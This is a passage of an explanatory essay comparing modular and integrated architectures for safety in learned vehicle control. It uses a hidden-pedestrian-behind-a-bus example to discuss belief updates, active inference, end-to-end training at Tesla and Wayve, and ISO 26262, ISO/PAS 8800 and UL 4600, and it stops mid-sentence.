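# Modular and Integrated Architectures for Safety in Learned Control Systems

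## What a control system can join or keep apart

A control system measures something about the world and acts to bring the world closer to a desired condition. A thermostat does this with one temperature reading and one switch. An automated car or a drone has a harder job because its sensors are noisy and miss much of what matters, and nobody can fully describe how its surroundings will behave. Such a system has to estimate the present state of the world from its measurements, update its model of how the world works, and choose actions. In a learned control system, engineers create some or all of these functions by fitting a program, usually a neural network, to data.

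In a modular design, engineers build the three functions as separate parts that exchange specified signals, such as a list of detected objects. Each of these signals is called an interface. In an integrated design, two or more of the functions share one model, one objective or one trained network. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from automated driving, where engineers disagree about which kind of design is more likely to fail dangerously.

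### A car, a bus and a pedestrian who may not be there

A car approaches a bus that has stopped at a crosswalk. Someone may be standing behind the bus, about to step out.

Control theory has a standard vocabulary for such a case, set out in Kreidl's (2025) *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, an unreviewed term paper from 2002. The state is the set of facts that makes the rest of the past irrelevant to the next choice. A measurement is a noisy reading that depends on the state. A control is any response that can affect what happens now or later, and a cost measures how bad each outcome would be.

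Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, apply these terms to a pedestrian behind an obstacle. Their state includes the car's position, speed and acceleration, and a variable that equals 1 if the pedestrian exists and 0 if not. If there is a pedestrian, the state also includes the pedestrian's motion and habits, such as how near the car must come before the pedestrian starts to walk. The car measures whether a pedestrian is visible and, if so, where. Its action is a forward and sideways acceleration, which the planner recomputes at every step.

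Learning happens over a longer timescale than estimation. It changes what the system expects behind buses in general, such as how often someone is there and how fast people step out, whereas estimation concerns only this bus. Chen and colleagues set their model by hand instead of learning it. In most of the systems described below, learning happens largely in training, before the software reaches the road.

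### State estimates and beliefs

A state estimate is the system's best single guess of the relevant facts, such as "no pedestrian" or "pedestrian, two metres from the kerb". A belief is a probability distribution over all possible states. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) writes it as b(s) = P(s | h), the probability of state s given the history h of actions and observations. Whether a pedestrian is present is one of the hidden facts in s.

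Bayes' rule turns an old belief into a new one. Suppose that someone is behind a stopped bus at this crosswalk one time in five. A camera can see under the bus, and a detector looks for feet. The detector fires 70 percent of the time when someone is there and 10 percent of the time when nobody is. This time it stays silent. Then

P(pedestrian | silence) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 0.08.

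Had it fired, the same sum would have given 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64.

After the silence, the probability of a pedestrian is 8 percent, so the best single guess is "no pedestrian". The guess would be the same if the probability were one in ten thousand. If a collision is a hundred times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, and slowing down prevents it, the car should slow down whenever the probability exceeds 1 percent. It should therefore brake in the first case but not the second, and a planner that receives only the guess can't tell them apart.

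If the camera cannot see under the bus, it is equally likely to detect nothing whether or not a pedestrian is there, so the belief should stay at 0.2. Chen and colleagues show how a program can get this wrong. The program represents its belief as many weighted hypotheses, each an imagined pedestrian whom the model moves forward in time. Eventually the model moves these pedestrians out from behind the obstacle, and because the camera sees nobody in the open, the update lowers their weights. In one simulated run, the belief in a pedestrian fell to zero while the view was still blocked. The car sped up, the pedestrian came into sight after about 4.2 seconds, and the car hit him. When the program instead returned each imagined pedestrian to the starting place for as long as that place stayed out of sight, the car slowed and passed safely. The collision was caused by the model of how people move,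 not by Bayes' rule, so a system that carries a belief still depends on that model for its caution.

### Four meanings of "integrated"

People who argue about integration often mean different things by it.

The functions of a control system can share a belief, so that they all work from the same probability distribution, even if they are separate programs. Kreidl shows that a controller that sits in one place and remembers everything it has measured and done can be split into two parts without changing the best achievable performance. An estimator computes the full belief, and a separate part turns that belief into an action.

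A control system can also have a shared objective, where one score governs perceiving, learning and acting. The most thorough version is active inference, in which all three minimise a single quantity, variational free energy. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) recommends that engineers use it instead of separately designed subsystems.

In joint training, usually called end-to-end training, engineers adjust all parts of a network together, so an error in the final trajectory also changes the part that interprets the camera image. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with the classical arrangement, in which perception, prediction and planning exchange only bounding boxes and trajectories. A jointly trained network can still have intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues,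 2026) calls such systems "modular end-to-end".

The last meaning concerns hardware and sensors, and is easy to miss in a software diagram. Two programs written by different teams can appear independent, but both will fail if they rely on the same camera and mud covers the lens. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

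A system can be integrated in one of these senses and modular in another. The robotaxi company Waymo reports in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it trains one large model end to end, with a single encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data. The model still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories. But the same model also generates signals for validating trajectories, so the verification layer may not be fully independent of it. Chen and colleagues use one principle for both belief updates and planning, but they propose to install the result as one module among several.

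### Four reference designs

The modules in Design 1 pass single estimates to each other. Perception outputs a box and a label for each object, prediction adds a likely path, and the planner steers around the result. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* notes that engineers can debug, improve and replace each module on its own. However, a box and a label omit the surrounding scene, which might have improved the decision, according to Kapse's narrative review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). At the bus, perception reports a bus and no pedestrian, so any caution has to come from a handwritten rule, such as slowing down near an obstructed view. Chen and colleagues tested such a rule in simulation, against pedestrians scripted to be difficult. The car collided in 41 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for a planner that reacted only to what was visible.

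Design 2 keeps the modules and lets them pass beliefs. The planner at the bus now receives "pedestrian, 8 percent". Chen and colleagues would use this design to put their planner into a real car. A vision-language model, a network that interprets images in words, would judge the scene and supply the initial probability, and a low-level controller would carry out the planned trajectory. In their results, the collision rate depended heavily on the initial probability, falling from 75 percent of runs when it was zero to 5.3 percent when it was 0.8.

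Design 3 joins the functions and covers two rather different kinds of system. In a belief model, as de Vries proposes, one explicit probabilistic model produces the state estimates, parameter updates and actions, so an engineer could look up the probability of a pedestrian behind the bus. In an end-to-end network, trained from sensor data to trajectory, the car may slow beside the bus without the network containing a readable estimate of that probability. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes two commercial examples of end-to-end networks. Wayve trained a single network for the whole driving task. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture; its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that modules had been much easier to debug but that human values had proved hard to write down as code.

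Design 4 is design 3 with a checker, a separate component that can veto or replace a proposed action. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes one that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. By the company's account this layer itself uses AI, so one should not picture a few lines of simple code. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, offer a more mathematical variant. They require

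P(S) ≥ 1 − ε,

where S is the event that the car keeps a minimum distance from every pedestrian, seen or unseen, over a set number of future steps, and ε is the risk the designer will tolerate. From this they derive a limit on the car's acceleration that engineers can impose on a learned controller. At the bus, the limit would bind before anyone came into view.

### Risk, average performance and proof

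Failure risk here means the rate of dangerous outcomes per hour or per mile in a stated operating domain, that is, on the roads and in the weather, light and traffic for which the maker intends the system. A rate without a domain means little, since a car that never leaves dry motorways will meet few hidden pedestrians. One can build the rate up from kinds of encounter:

risk per mile = Σ (encounters of kind i per mile) × (probability of a dangerous outcome in each).

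Simulations usually measure how often hard encounters end in a collision, but not how often such encounters occur. If encounters as hard as those in Chen and colleagues' simulation occurred once in a million miles, the 5.3 percent collision rate they found would add one collision in about 19 million miles. If such encounters occurred once in a thousand miles, it would add one in about 19,000 miles, which no regulator would accept.

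The same experiment shows that a system can perform well on average and still be unsafe. One rival method, a network that had learned to drive by trial and error, got past the obstacle in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 for the belief-based planner, and kept a larger average distance from the pedestrian. But it collided in 27.5 percent of runs, and the averages look good because they exclude those runs. The belief-based planner itself became safer but slower when the researchers raised the share of imagined pedestrians who behave erratically from none to 80 percent. Its collision rate fell from 9.5 to 2.3 percent, and its average crossing took more than a second longer. These results come from one group's idealised simulator with three rival methods, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

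The third quantity is how well anyone can demonstrate the risk. Regulators care about this in its own right. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, from Connected Automated Driving, reports that the draft of January 2026 would require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The UN rules that followed in June oblige manufacturers to demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk and to keep reporting on performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). A very safe car could still fail this requirement if its maker could not show why it was safe. According to Ullrich and colleagues, AI components tend to raise accuracy, which helps safety, but the lack of ways to validate them raises the danger of a catastrophic error once no human is there to catch it. A change of architecture may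 therefore lower the risk but make it harder to demonstrate, or do the reverse.

### Three positions

Supporters of joining the functions believe that one model, with a single way of representing uncertainty, will cope better with missing data, failed sensors and short deadlines than parts designed separately and then connected. De Vries argues this from theory and presents no comparison with existing methods.

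Advocates of modular architectures argue that fixed interfaces let engineers assure and update each part without assuring the whole system again. Ullrich and colleagues set out this argument clearly, although they expect full autonomy to need looser connections.

Those who favor an integrated system with an independent checker, including Waymo, hold that a large trained model drives best but that nobody should trust it without supervision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that commercial rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

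Advocates of modular and integrated designs disagree on several questions that evidence can help answer. Does an interface discard information that would have prevented a collision, and if so, would passing beliefs across it be enough, or must the functions be joined? When can engineers design the estimator without regard to the controller, given that a car may edge out past the bus to improve its estimate? In a shared model, however, the goal of getting past the bus might lower the estimated chance that someone is behind it. Learning on the road makes both designs riskier, since an update in one place may disrupt parts that engineers had already tested. The two camps also disagree about whether a small perception error grows more as it passes from module to module or inside a single network, where it is harder to find. A checker helps only to the extent that it does not fail together with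 the controller it supervises, which depends on what the two share, starting with the sensors that face the bus.

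## The case for one model that estimates, learns and acts

Supporters of a single model object that when separate teams build the detector, the predictor and the planner, each team picks its own measure of success, and someone has to decide in advance what each part will pass to the next. Active inference researchers use this argument to support a belief model, while Wayve and Tesla use it to support end-to-end networks.

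### Free energy as a single objective

Active inference scores a belief by its variational free energy. Write y for what the sensors report, x for the hidden state, q(x) for the system's current belief, and p(x, y) for the probability that its model gives to that state and that report together. In the form that de Vries uses, give or take notation, the free energy is

F = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x, y)] = −log p(y) + KL(q(x) ‖ p(x | y)).

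The surprisal, −log p(y), is large when the model assigned a low probability to the sensor readings y. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the system's belief, a probability distribution, is from the exact distribution given by Bayes' rule. It is zero only when the two match.

In the bus example, the prior probability that someone is there is 20 percent, and the detector is silent. The model gives silence a probability of 0.78, so the surprisal is −ln 0.78, or about 0.25. The free energy is 0.33 if the system is certain nobody is there, and also 0.33 if it ignores the detector and keeps its estimate at 20 percent. The free energy is lowest, at 0.25, when the estimate is 8 percent, which is the result Bayes' rule gave.

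Minimising F therefore reproduces Bayes' rule if the system can search through every possible belief, which is impossible in a realistic model. De Vries gives the example of a model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, for which Bayes' rule requires summing 10⁸⁰ terms. So the engineer restricts q to a manageable family, such as bell curves, and the system looks for the member of that family with the lowest F. Learning uses the same formula with the model's parameters in place of the state.

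Actions are harder to fit into this scheme, because the measurements that they will lead to have not arrived yet. Active inference scores each policy u, meaning a sequence of future actions, by its expected free energy:

G(u) = KL(q(x | u) ‖ p̂(x)) + E[H(q(y | x))].

Here q(x | u) is the future that the model predicts under the policy, and p̂(x) is a distribution over the states that the designer prefers. The KL term, called "risk" in this literature, measures how far the predicted future lies from the preferred one, not a failure rate per mile. The ambiguity term is the average entropy H of the sensor readings, or how unpredictable they would be even if the state were known. Policies with a low G get a high probability. In de Vries's example, a robot footballer that cannot see the ball therefore moves to a better viewpoint before it commits to a play. He adds a novelty term for learning,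 which favours policies whose results would reduce the system's uncertainty about its own parameters.

Supporters like this arrangement because designers don't have to add a separate exploration routine to the planner and tune a weight between the two. However, the preferences still contain that weight. Suppose the car can keep back from the bus and rely on its foot detector, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. Or it can edge out quickly for a view that is wrong only once in a hundred readings, with a 2 in 100 chance of a collision. Ambiguity is 0.38 for keeping back and 0.06 for edging out. If the designer's preferred distribution gives a collision a one in a million chance, the risk terms are 0.0004 for keeping back and 0.18 for edging out. Edging out has the lower total, 0.23 against 0.38, so the car accepts a 2 percent chance of hitting someone to get a better view. It keeps back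 only if the designer lowers the preferred probability of a collision to about one in two billion.

The figures are invented, but any designer who uses this objective must make the same trade-off. De Vries sees an advantage in active inference keeping preferences inside the model, whereas in reinforcement learning an engineer writes a reward function. Someone must still write down those preferences or find data from which the system can learn them.

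The formula for G also needs assumptions beyond those behind the formula for F. De Vries derives it by adding two priors to the model, which he describes as modelling commitments. One favours policies that keep the future open, and the other favours states with informative readings. Their effect depends on how the designer models the sensors, because ambiguity measures how noisy the readings are, not how much the car doesn't know. If a bus blocks the camera's view and the camera reports nothing regardless of what is behind it, the readings are perfectly predictable and their ambiguity is zero. The ambiguity term would give the car a reason to go and look only if the designer modelled the blocked view as noisy.

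### Deadlines, lost sensors and low batteries

De Vries's engineering argument concerns robots that run short of time, data or power. A conventional robot might combine a perception network, a search-based planner, a low-level controller and a learning algorithm, each with its own objective and software. He argues that in practice such a robot is often brittle at the interfaces between these parts, and that engineers have to protect each part separately against late data or a weak battery.

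He would instead run the whole model as a factor graph, a network of small computing nodes that each hold one local piece of the model, such as how a pedestrian's position depends on its position a moment earlier. A node multiplies the messages from its neighbours by its own piece of the model, sums over the variables that the recipient does not need, and passes the result on. For seven linked variables with ten values each, computing one probability by brute force takes on the order of a million operations, while passing local messages takes a few thousand at most. In the "reactive" version, a node recomputes only when an incoming message changes.

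De Vries attributes several benefits to this design. The system can stop passing messages at any moment and act on its current beliefs, which matters because an automated car may have only tens of milliseconds before a collision with an oncoming vehicle becomes unavoidable. If a sensor fails, its messages stop and the beliefs that depended on it drift back towards their prior values, while the rest of the graph keeps working. When power runs low, the nodes exchange fewer messages or use cruder approximations, so accuracy falls gradually. The graph can also grow or shrink as the number of nearby road users varies, for example between two and twenty.

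A chain of modules that wait for one another handles these difficulties badly, but an answer that is available at any moment may be a poor one. De Vries accepts that the system will sometimes have to act before its messages have settled. A conventional module with a worst-case timing analysis is less flexible, but its engineers know it will finish its calculation by the deadline. The fallback for a lost sensor is likewise only as cautious as the model it uses. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, a faulty model of how pedestrians move removed the possibility of a hidden pedestrian from the car's belief while the car still could not see behind the obstacle.

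The tolerance to lost sensors also comes largely from dividing the model into pieces that exchange probabilistic messages. A modular design whose parts pass beliefs to one another works in much the same way, so De Vries's argument is strongest against modules that pass single estimates and weaker against Design 2 from the previous section.

He offers no benchmark comparison, and he himself calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". He writes that researchers have demonstrated most of the claimed advantages in small experiments, but not in large systems that run in real time. He also concedes that conventional methods work well in stable, narrowly defined settings.

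### A block and an unexpected force

*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) compares the two kinds of controller in a small simulation of a 1 kg block that slides without friction along a line. The block starts at a random position and speed, and the controller has to bring it to rest at position zero despite noise in both the motion and the sensors.

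The modular controller has two parts, a Kalman-Bucy filter and a linear-quadratic regulator. The filter keeps a running estimate of the block's position and velocity. It predicts where the block should be from the laws of motion and the force the controller has just applied, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of its difference from the measurement. The regulator multiplies the estimate by a set of gains to produce the next push, using the gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort.

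The active-inference controller uses a deliberately false model, in which an imaginary spring pulls the block to zero and an imaginary damper slows it. It uses this model to predict its sensor readings and, without any record of its own commands, changes the force on the block to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

Baltieri and Buckley ran each controller from five random starting points, and both brought the block to the target every time. They then added an outside force that neither controller's model included. Under the filter and regulator, the block approached the target and then drifted away, and the filter's estimates became inaccurate. Under active inference, the block stayed on target even though that controller's estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate, because the goal is built into those estimates.

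Taken alone, the result looks like good evidence for joining estimation and control. The rule that produced it is simple, however:

da/dt = −π₀(y − μ) − π₁(y′ − μ′) − π₂(y″ − μ″).

Here a is the force the controller applies; y, y′ and y″ are the measured position, velocity and acceleration; μ, μ′ and μ″ are the model's predictions of them; and each π is the weight the controller gives the corresponding sensor. The rule sets the rate at which the force changes, so the force keeps growing for as long as the block stays to one side of the target.

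If a controller pushes a block back toward its target with half a newton for every metre of error, a steady outside force of 2 newtons will make the block settle and stay four metres from the target, where the two forces balance. A controller that accumulates the error keeps pushing harder until the error is gone, at which point its own force exactly cancels the outside one. Engineers call this integral control, and it works without information about where the force came from.

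Baltieri and Buckley show that their active-inference controller is equivalent to a PID controller, a standard design that combines the present error, its accumulated sum (the integral term) and its rate of change. They attribute the modular controller's drift to its lack of an integral term. A modular controller can have an integral term and still keep its filter and regulator separate, but the experiment did not include that version. Only the active-inference controller had an acceleration sensor, which responds immediately to an outside force. Baltieri and Buckley also did not tune the regulator's settings. Given these limitations, the result is very weak evidence about whether integrating estimation and control helps.

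Baltieri and Buckley (2018) give the more general argument behind the experiment in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*. They point out that the proof that estimation and control can be designed separately assumes an estimator that knows every force acting on the system, including the system's own commands. Other assumptions in the proof can hold approximately, but they see no clear sense in which this one can. Their main target is the study of brains, where researchers dispute whether the senses receive an accurate copy of each motor command. They grant that this copy is easy to supply in robotics. Gusts of wind and shoves from passers-by are still unknown to a robot, so it needs some way to compensate for them, but the PID result shows that this can be quite modest.

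### Free energy and ordinary feedback

The same equivalence supports a common objection to the whole framework. One can describe a heater with a thermostat set to 20 degrees as a system that expects 20 degrees and acts to avoid being surprised. Critics accept this description but say that one can already predict everything the heater will do by treating it as a feedback loop, with less effort and fewer misleading words.

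Their complaint is mainly about the free energy principle, the broad claim that any system which keeps itself intact behaves as if it minimised free energy. If the principle holds for all such systems by construction, it cannot predict which of them will learn, how well they will learn or when they will fail. A statement such as "organisms learn a model of their surroundings in order to minimise free energy" then adds a separate hypothesis that might be false. A very simple organism in surroundings that never changed would have nothing to learn, yet the principle would still apply to it. De Vries concedes part of this, writing that reading a system's internal states as beliefs about the world is an interpretation that the equations of motion do not require.

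Defenders answer that the critics confuse the free energy principle with active inference. They compare the principle to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion. Hamiltonian mechanics also predicts nothing until someone specifies the system, but physicists value it because it makes certain problems easier. Active inference is a more specific theory of how a system computes its beliefs and actions, and it could turn out to be wrong. Some defenders add that they want a precise account of what it means for a physical object to have beliefs at all, and that the principle was never mainly a method for building better machines.

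For an engineer, the answer is reasonable but is little help with safety. De Vries's practical claim, that one objective and one kind of computation leave less to build and protect, depends on how particular systems perform, not on whether the principle is profound. Even some defenders accept that one can translate an active-inference agent into a reinforcement-learning agent and back, with suitable choices of reward and inference method. If so, any difference in failure rates would have to come from the specific model, approximations and sensors.

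### Training every part for driving

The engineers at Wayve and Tesla make their case without free energy. Their starting point is what a training procedure corrects. In a modular car, engineers typically train the perception network to match labelled images. Unless someone adds a special weight, a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as a missed pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb. End-to-end training starts from an error L in the final driving action a and works backwards:

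∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂z) × (∂z/∂θ).

Here θ is an adjustable number in the part of the network that reads the image, and z is the signal that part passes on. The formula gives how much a small change in θ would alter the driving error, and training adjusts θ accordingly, so perception improves in whatever way helps the driving. Engineers also do not have to specify what z contains, because training shapes it along with everything else. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave this as one of the company's reasons in an online post, translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025).

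In a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that the interface between perception and planning is badly defined and can be "very lossy", and that carrying uncertainty through a whole modular system is really hard. He showed two Tesla drives. In one, the car waited for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In the other, it reversed and went round some geese that were standing still. A list of detected objects would contain several birds in both cases. An engineer could add an entry for whether each bird means to cross, but would always miss some further distinction.

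Elluswamy's other main reason is that human values are hard to write as code. In one example, a car could either drive through a large puddle or move into the oncoming lane. Moving into the oncoming lane is normally much worse, but here the road ahead was visibly empty. A programmer would have to decide how many points to deduct for a splash and how many for crossing the line. Braking poses the same problem, since the right moment to begin depends on speed, comfort and the situation. Tesla instead learns such judgements from human driving, and Elluswamy said its fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day.

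Wayve makes a similar argument. In Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that rival systems need "an army of engineers" to write rules that typically cannot handle a complex environment. Wayve also presents this as a safety argument, because its engineers believe that nobody can write adequate rules for very unusual situations, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, said that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in those situations, while human drivers stay safe by adapting cautiously when they do not know what is coming.

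In Tesla's most striking example, a car spun out of control on a motorway, and the Tesla behind it began braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the spinning car hit the barrier and bounced back into the lane. Elluswamy takes this as a sign that the network had learned to anticipate the rebound. It may have, but a network that had only learned to brake hard whenever a car ahead moves strangely would have produced the same video, and Tesla chose which videos to show.

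The two companies' argument conflates learning a planner from data with joining it to perception in one network. A separate planner can also learn from human driving, with a list of objects as its input. The puddle example is therefore a reason to learn preferences instead of writing them down, but it leaves open whether perception and planning should share a network. The birds example is better evidence for joining them, because the problem there is what perception passes to the planner. Even so, a modular design could pass beliefs or a richer learned signal, and Elluswamy's objection is only that carrying uncertainty across modules is hard.

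Training can also discard information. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* estimates that thirty seconds of driving supply about two billion pieces of input, which the network has to reduce to two outputs, steering and acceleration. Elluswamy says the difficulty is doing this without learning accidental correlations. The network keeps whatever information improved the driving in the training data. If those data contain few people stepping out from behind buses, training will do little to make the network track a pair of feet under the bus, and no engineer will have specified that it should.

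Tesla's argument about deadlines is almost the reverse of de Vries's. Tesla argues that a single network performs the same calculation every time, so its delay is predictable, whereas modular software with many branches can take longer in some scenes than in others. De Vries wants the amount of computation to vary and the system to cope with that. Tesla's delay is predictable only while the network turns images directly into actions. Elluswamy also describes letting the model reason for longer in situations that need it, which he acknowledges takes extra time.

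Both companies say their networks are less opaque than people suppose. Wayve's system maps the unfolding traffic and identifies safe paths through it. Tesla's engineers can have their model output the positions of objects, the state of traffic lights or an explanation in words, which Elluswamy says helps them debug the system and provides some assurance of safety. But he also says that only the control actions matter in the end and that everything else is auxiliary. A network can correctly identify a pedestrian in one output while its steering depends on something else, so a correct output is weak evidence of why the car acted as it did. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software, yet its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, says it is difficult to see how the system makes decisions, according to the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

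Neither company compares failure rates in its statements. Wayve says it has tested its system successfully in hundreds of cities without mapping them first, which is evidence that the system adapts to new places. IoT Insider reports that a trained driver supervises the car when Wayve carries passengers in London. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to reach the market faster than traditional ones. But he added, in the same Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

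Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part, because a network can match recorded driving very well but drive badly once its own actions change its inputs. Tesla therefore built a neural-network simulator in which engineers rerun old failures with new software. In his example, a car had passed rather close to a pedestrian, and the newer network began to move aside as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a vehicle. This was a quicker reaction to a visible person, but the example did not test whether the network would have slowed for someone still hidden.

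## The case for separate modules

When Tesla reruns an old failure with new software, its engineers learn whether the whole car now behaves better. Safety engineers have traditionally started from an accident they want to prevent, given each part of the machine a role in preventing it, and checked that each part performs its role. Advocates of modular designs only need to claim that a car built this way is easier to check and repair, not that it drives better.

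### From a hazard to a requirement for each part

The car industry's version of this procedure is ISO 26262, an international standard for dangers from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. As Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) describe in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, engineers list the hazardous events, set a safety goal for each, and give the goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits its level, which determines how rigorously they must design, document and test.

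The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether a driver could still prevent it. Kölbl and Leue (2018), in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, used these three factors to rate a complete automated driving system. They assumed that a failure could kill, that the system would be active for more than a tenth of the vehicle's operating time, and that a surprised driver would rarely be able to prevent the harm. All three of their safety goals therefore received level D.

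At the bus, the hazard is that the car passes too fast to stop for someone who steps out. A suitable safety goal would be that the car can always stop before the first place where a hidden person could enter its path. If v is the speed, t the total delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / 2a.

Suppose the brakes can slow the car at 6 metres per second squared and the total delay is half a second. At 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h, the car travels 3 metres during the delay and 3 more while braking. So it must be going no faster than 6 metres per second when it is 6 metres from the corner of the bus.

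Engineers can now divide the half second among the modules. Perception gets 0.2 seconds to report a person who comes into view, the planner gets 0.1 seconds to respond, and the brakes get 0.2 seconds to reach full force. Perception must also report which parts of the road it cannot see, and the planner must keep to the speed the formula allows for the nearest of them. The modules can meet these requirements without detecting the hidden pedestrian.

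The figures are invented, but real teams face the same difficulty. The formula allows only 2.7 metres per second two metres from the corner, and zero at the corner. For the car to get past the bus, engineers must add an assumption about people, such as how fast anyone steps out, and combine it with the gap the car leaves at its side. This assumption belongs to no module, so if it is wrong, the car can hit someone even when every module meets its requirement.

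### Keeping a fault inside one module

Dividing the work helps only if a fault in one part leaves the other parts working. ISO 26262 calls this property freedom from interference. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the standard's first edition, which defines it as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one element fails and makes another element of the same vehicle function fail.

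If a car's route display shares a data network with perception, a faulty display can flood the network with messages and delay a warning about a pedestrian. If the warning arrives half a second late, a car moving at 6 metres per second might travel 3 metres further before it brakes, even though the perception software and the brakes work correctly. Engineers can prevent such interference by reserving network time for each sender and giving each program its own memory and share of the processor. Once they have shown that the display cannot disturb the braking function, they don't need to develop the display to the same safety level as the brakes.

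Freedom from interference covers only cascading failures, not common-cause failures such as a muddy shared lens, as the certification firm exida points out in *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent failures. Freedom from interference also does not protect the car from a wrong message that arrives on time. If perception wrongly reports an empty road, the planner may speed up while working as intended.

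Automated driving also makes the separation harder. Kölbl and Leue note that ISO 26262 treats functions such as steering and airbags in isolation, and that older cars often ran each one on its own control unit. An automated car runs many cooperating functions on a few shared processors. Engineers usually respond to a fault by switching off the faulty part, but in an automated car there is no driver to take over the steering. Kölbl and Leue therefore analysed the whole driving function as one unit. Their safety goals were that driving commands always reach the vehicle, that a failure triggers an emergency mode, and that this mode lasts long enough for the car to reach a safe place.

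They then ran a program that searches a model of the architecture for sequences of faults that would violate a goal. Engineers can move a function to another processor in the model and repeat the search with little effort. An explicit architecture makes this kind of analysis possible, although this one left out the behaviour of neural networks.

The same division limits retesting. Suppose the perception team has a new detector that finds more pedestrians but needs 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2. The car would travel 1.8 metres further before braking, so the engineers know before any test drive that the planner must slow to 4.9 metres per second at the 6-metre mark. If the detector instead stays within its 0.2 seconds and meets its other requirements, the planner and brake teams can keep most of their existing test results. However, ISO 26262 still requires the final safety validation to be done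 on the whole vehicle.

### What the standards ask for

Carmakers work with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. A new edition is in preparation, and the twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management, has a start date of 14 October 2026. The safety company UL, in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, expected publication in 2027 at the earliest and said the new edition would adapt the software part to machine learning.

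The standard's existing text suits modular software. It describes a software architecture as a hierarchy of interacting components and calls for components of limited size, each with a coherent job. Of the 75 software techniques that Salay and colleagues counted, 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. A network that turns camera images directly into steering has no such units, so Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, though the standard itself does not contain this advice. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the standard's software requirements one by one, likewise assumes that engineers use machine learning only inside individual components.

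ISO 26262 also leaves out much of what worries people about learned perception. It covers malfunctions, and the draft of Part 8 explicitly excludes nominal performance. A detector that misses a pedestrian while its hardware and software work as designed has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of insufficiency, including situations the designers did not expect. However, five Nvidia engineers consider its guidance on analysing architectures limited (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025, *HySAFE-AI*).

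*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both of these standards to AI. Its introduction says that it is not restricted to particular AI methods, so it applies to integrated networks as well as to learned modules. It also says that the field changes too quickly for detailed product requirements, so the maker must argue that the AI elements in its own project are safe enough. The document has clauses on choosing an architecture, analysing its safety and approving a retrained model, and an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks.

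UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, relies on the same kind of argument. The current edition, the third, is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The maker writes a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, the argument must account for misleading sensor data, biased training data and inaccurate simulations.

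A company can seek approval for an integrated design, but it cannot easily reuse the older methods. Those methods rely on showing that each component of a modular car meets a requirement and tracing that requirement back to a hazard. A company that uses a single network has to find another way to support the same claim.

### Promises between modules

A module's guarantee usually holds only if the module receives suitable input. For example, the planner can stop in time if the perception module promptly reports people in view. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers write a contract for each module, stating what property its output will have if its input has some other property. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) uses this method to split one safety property into two contracts, one for the conventional parts of the system and one for the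 learned part.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the rule as

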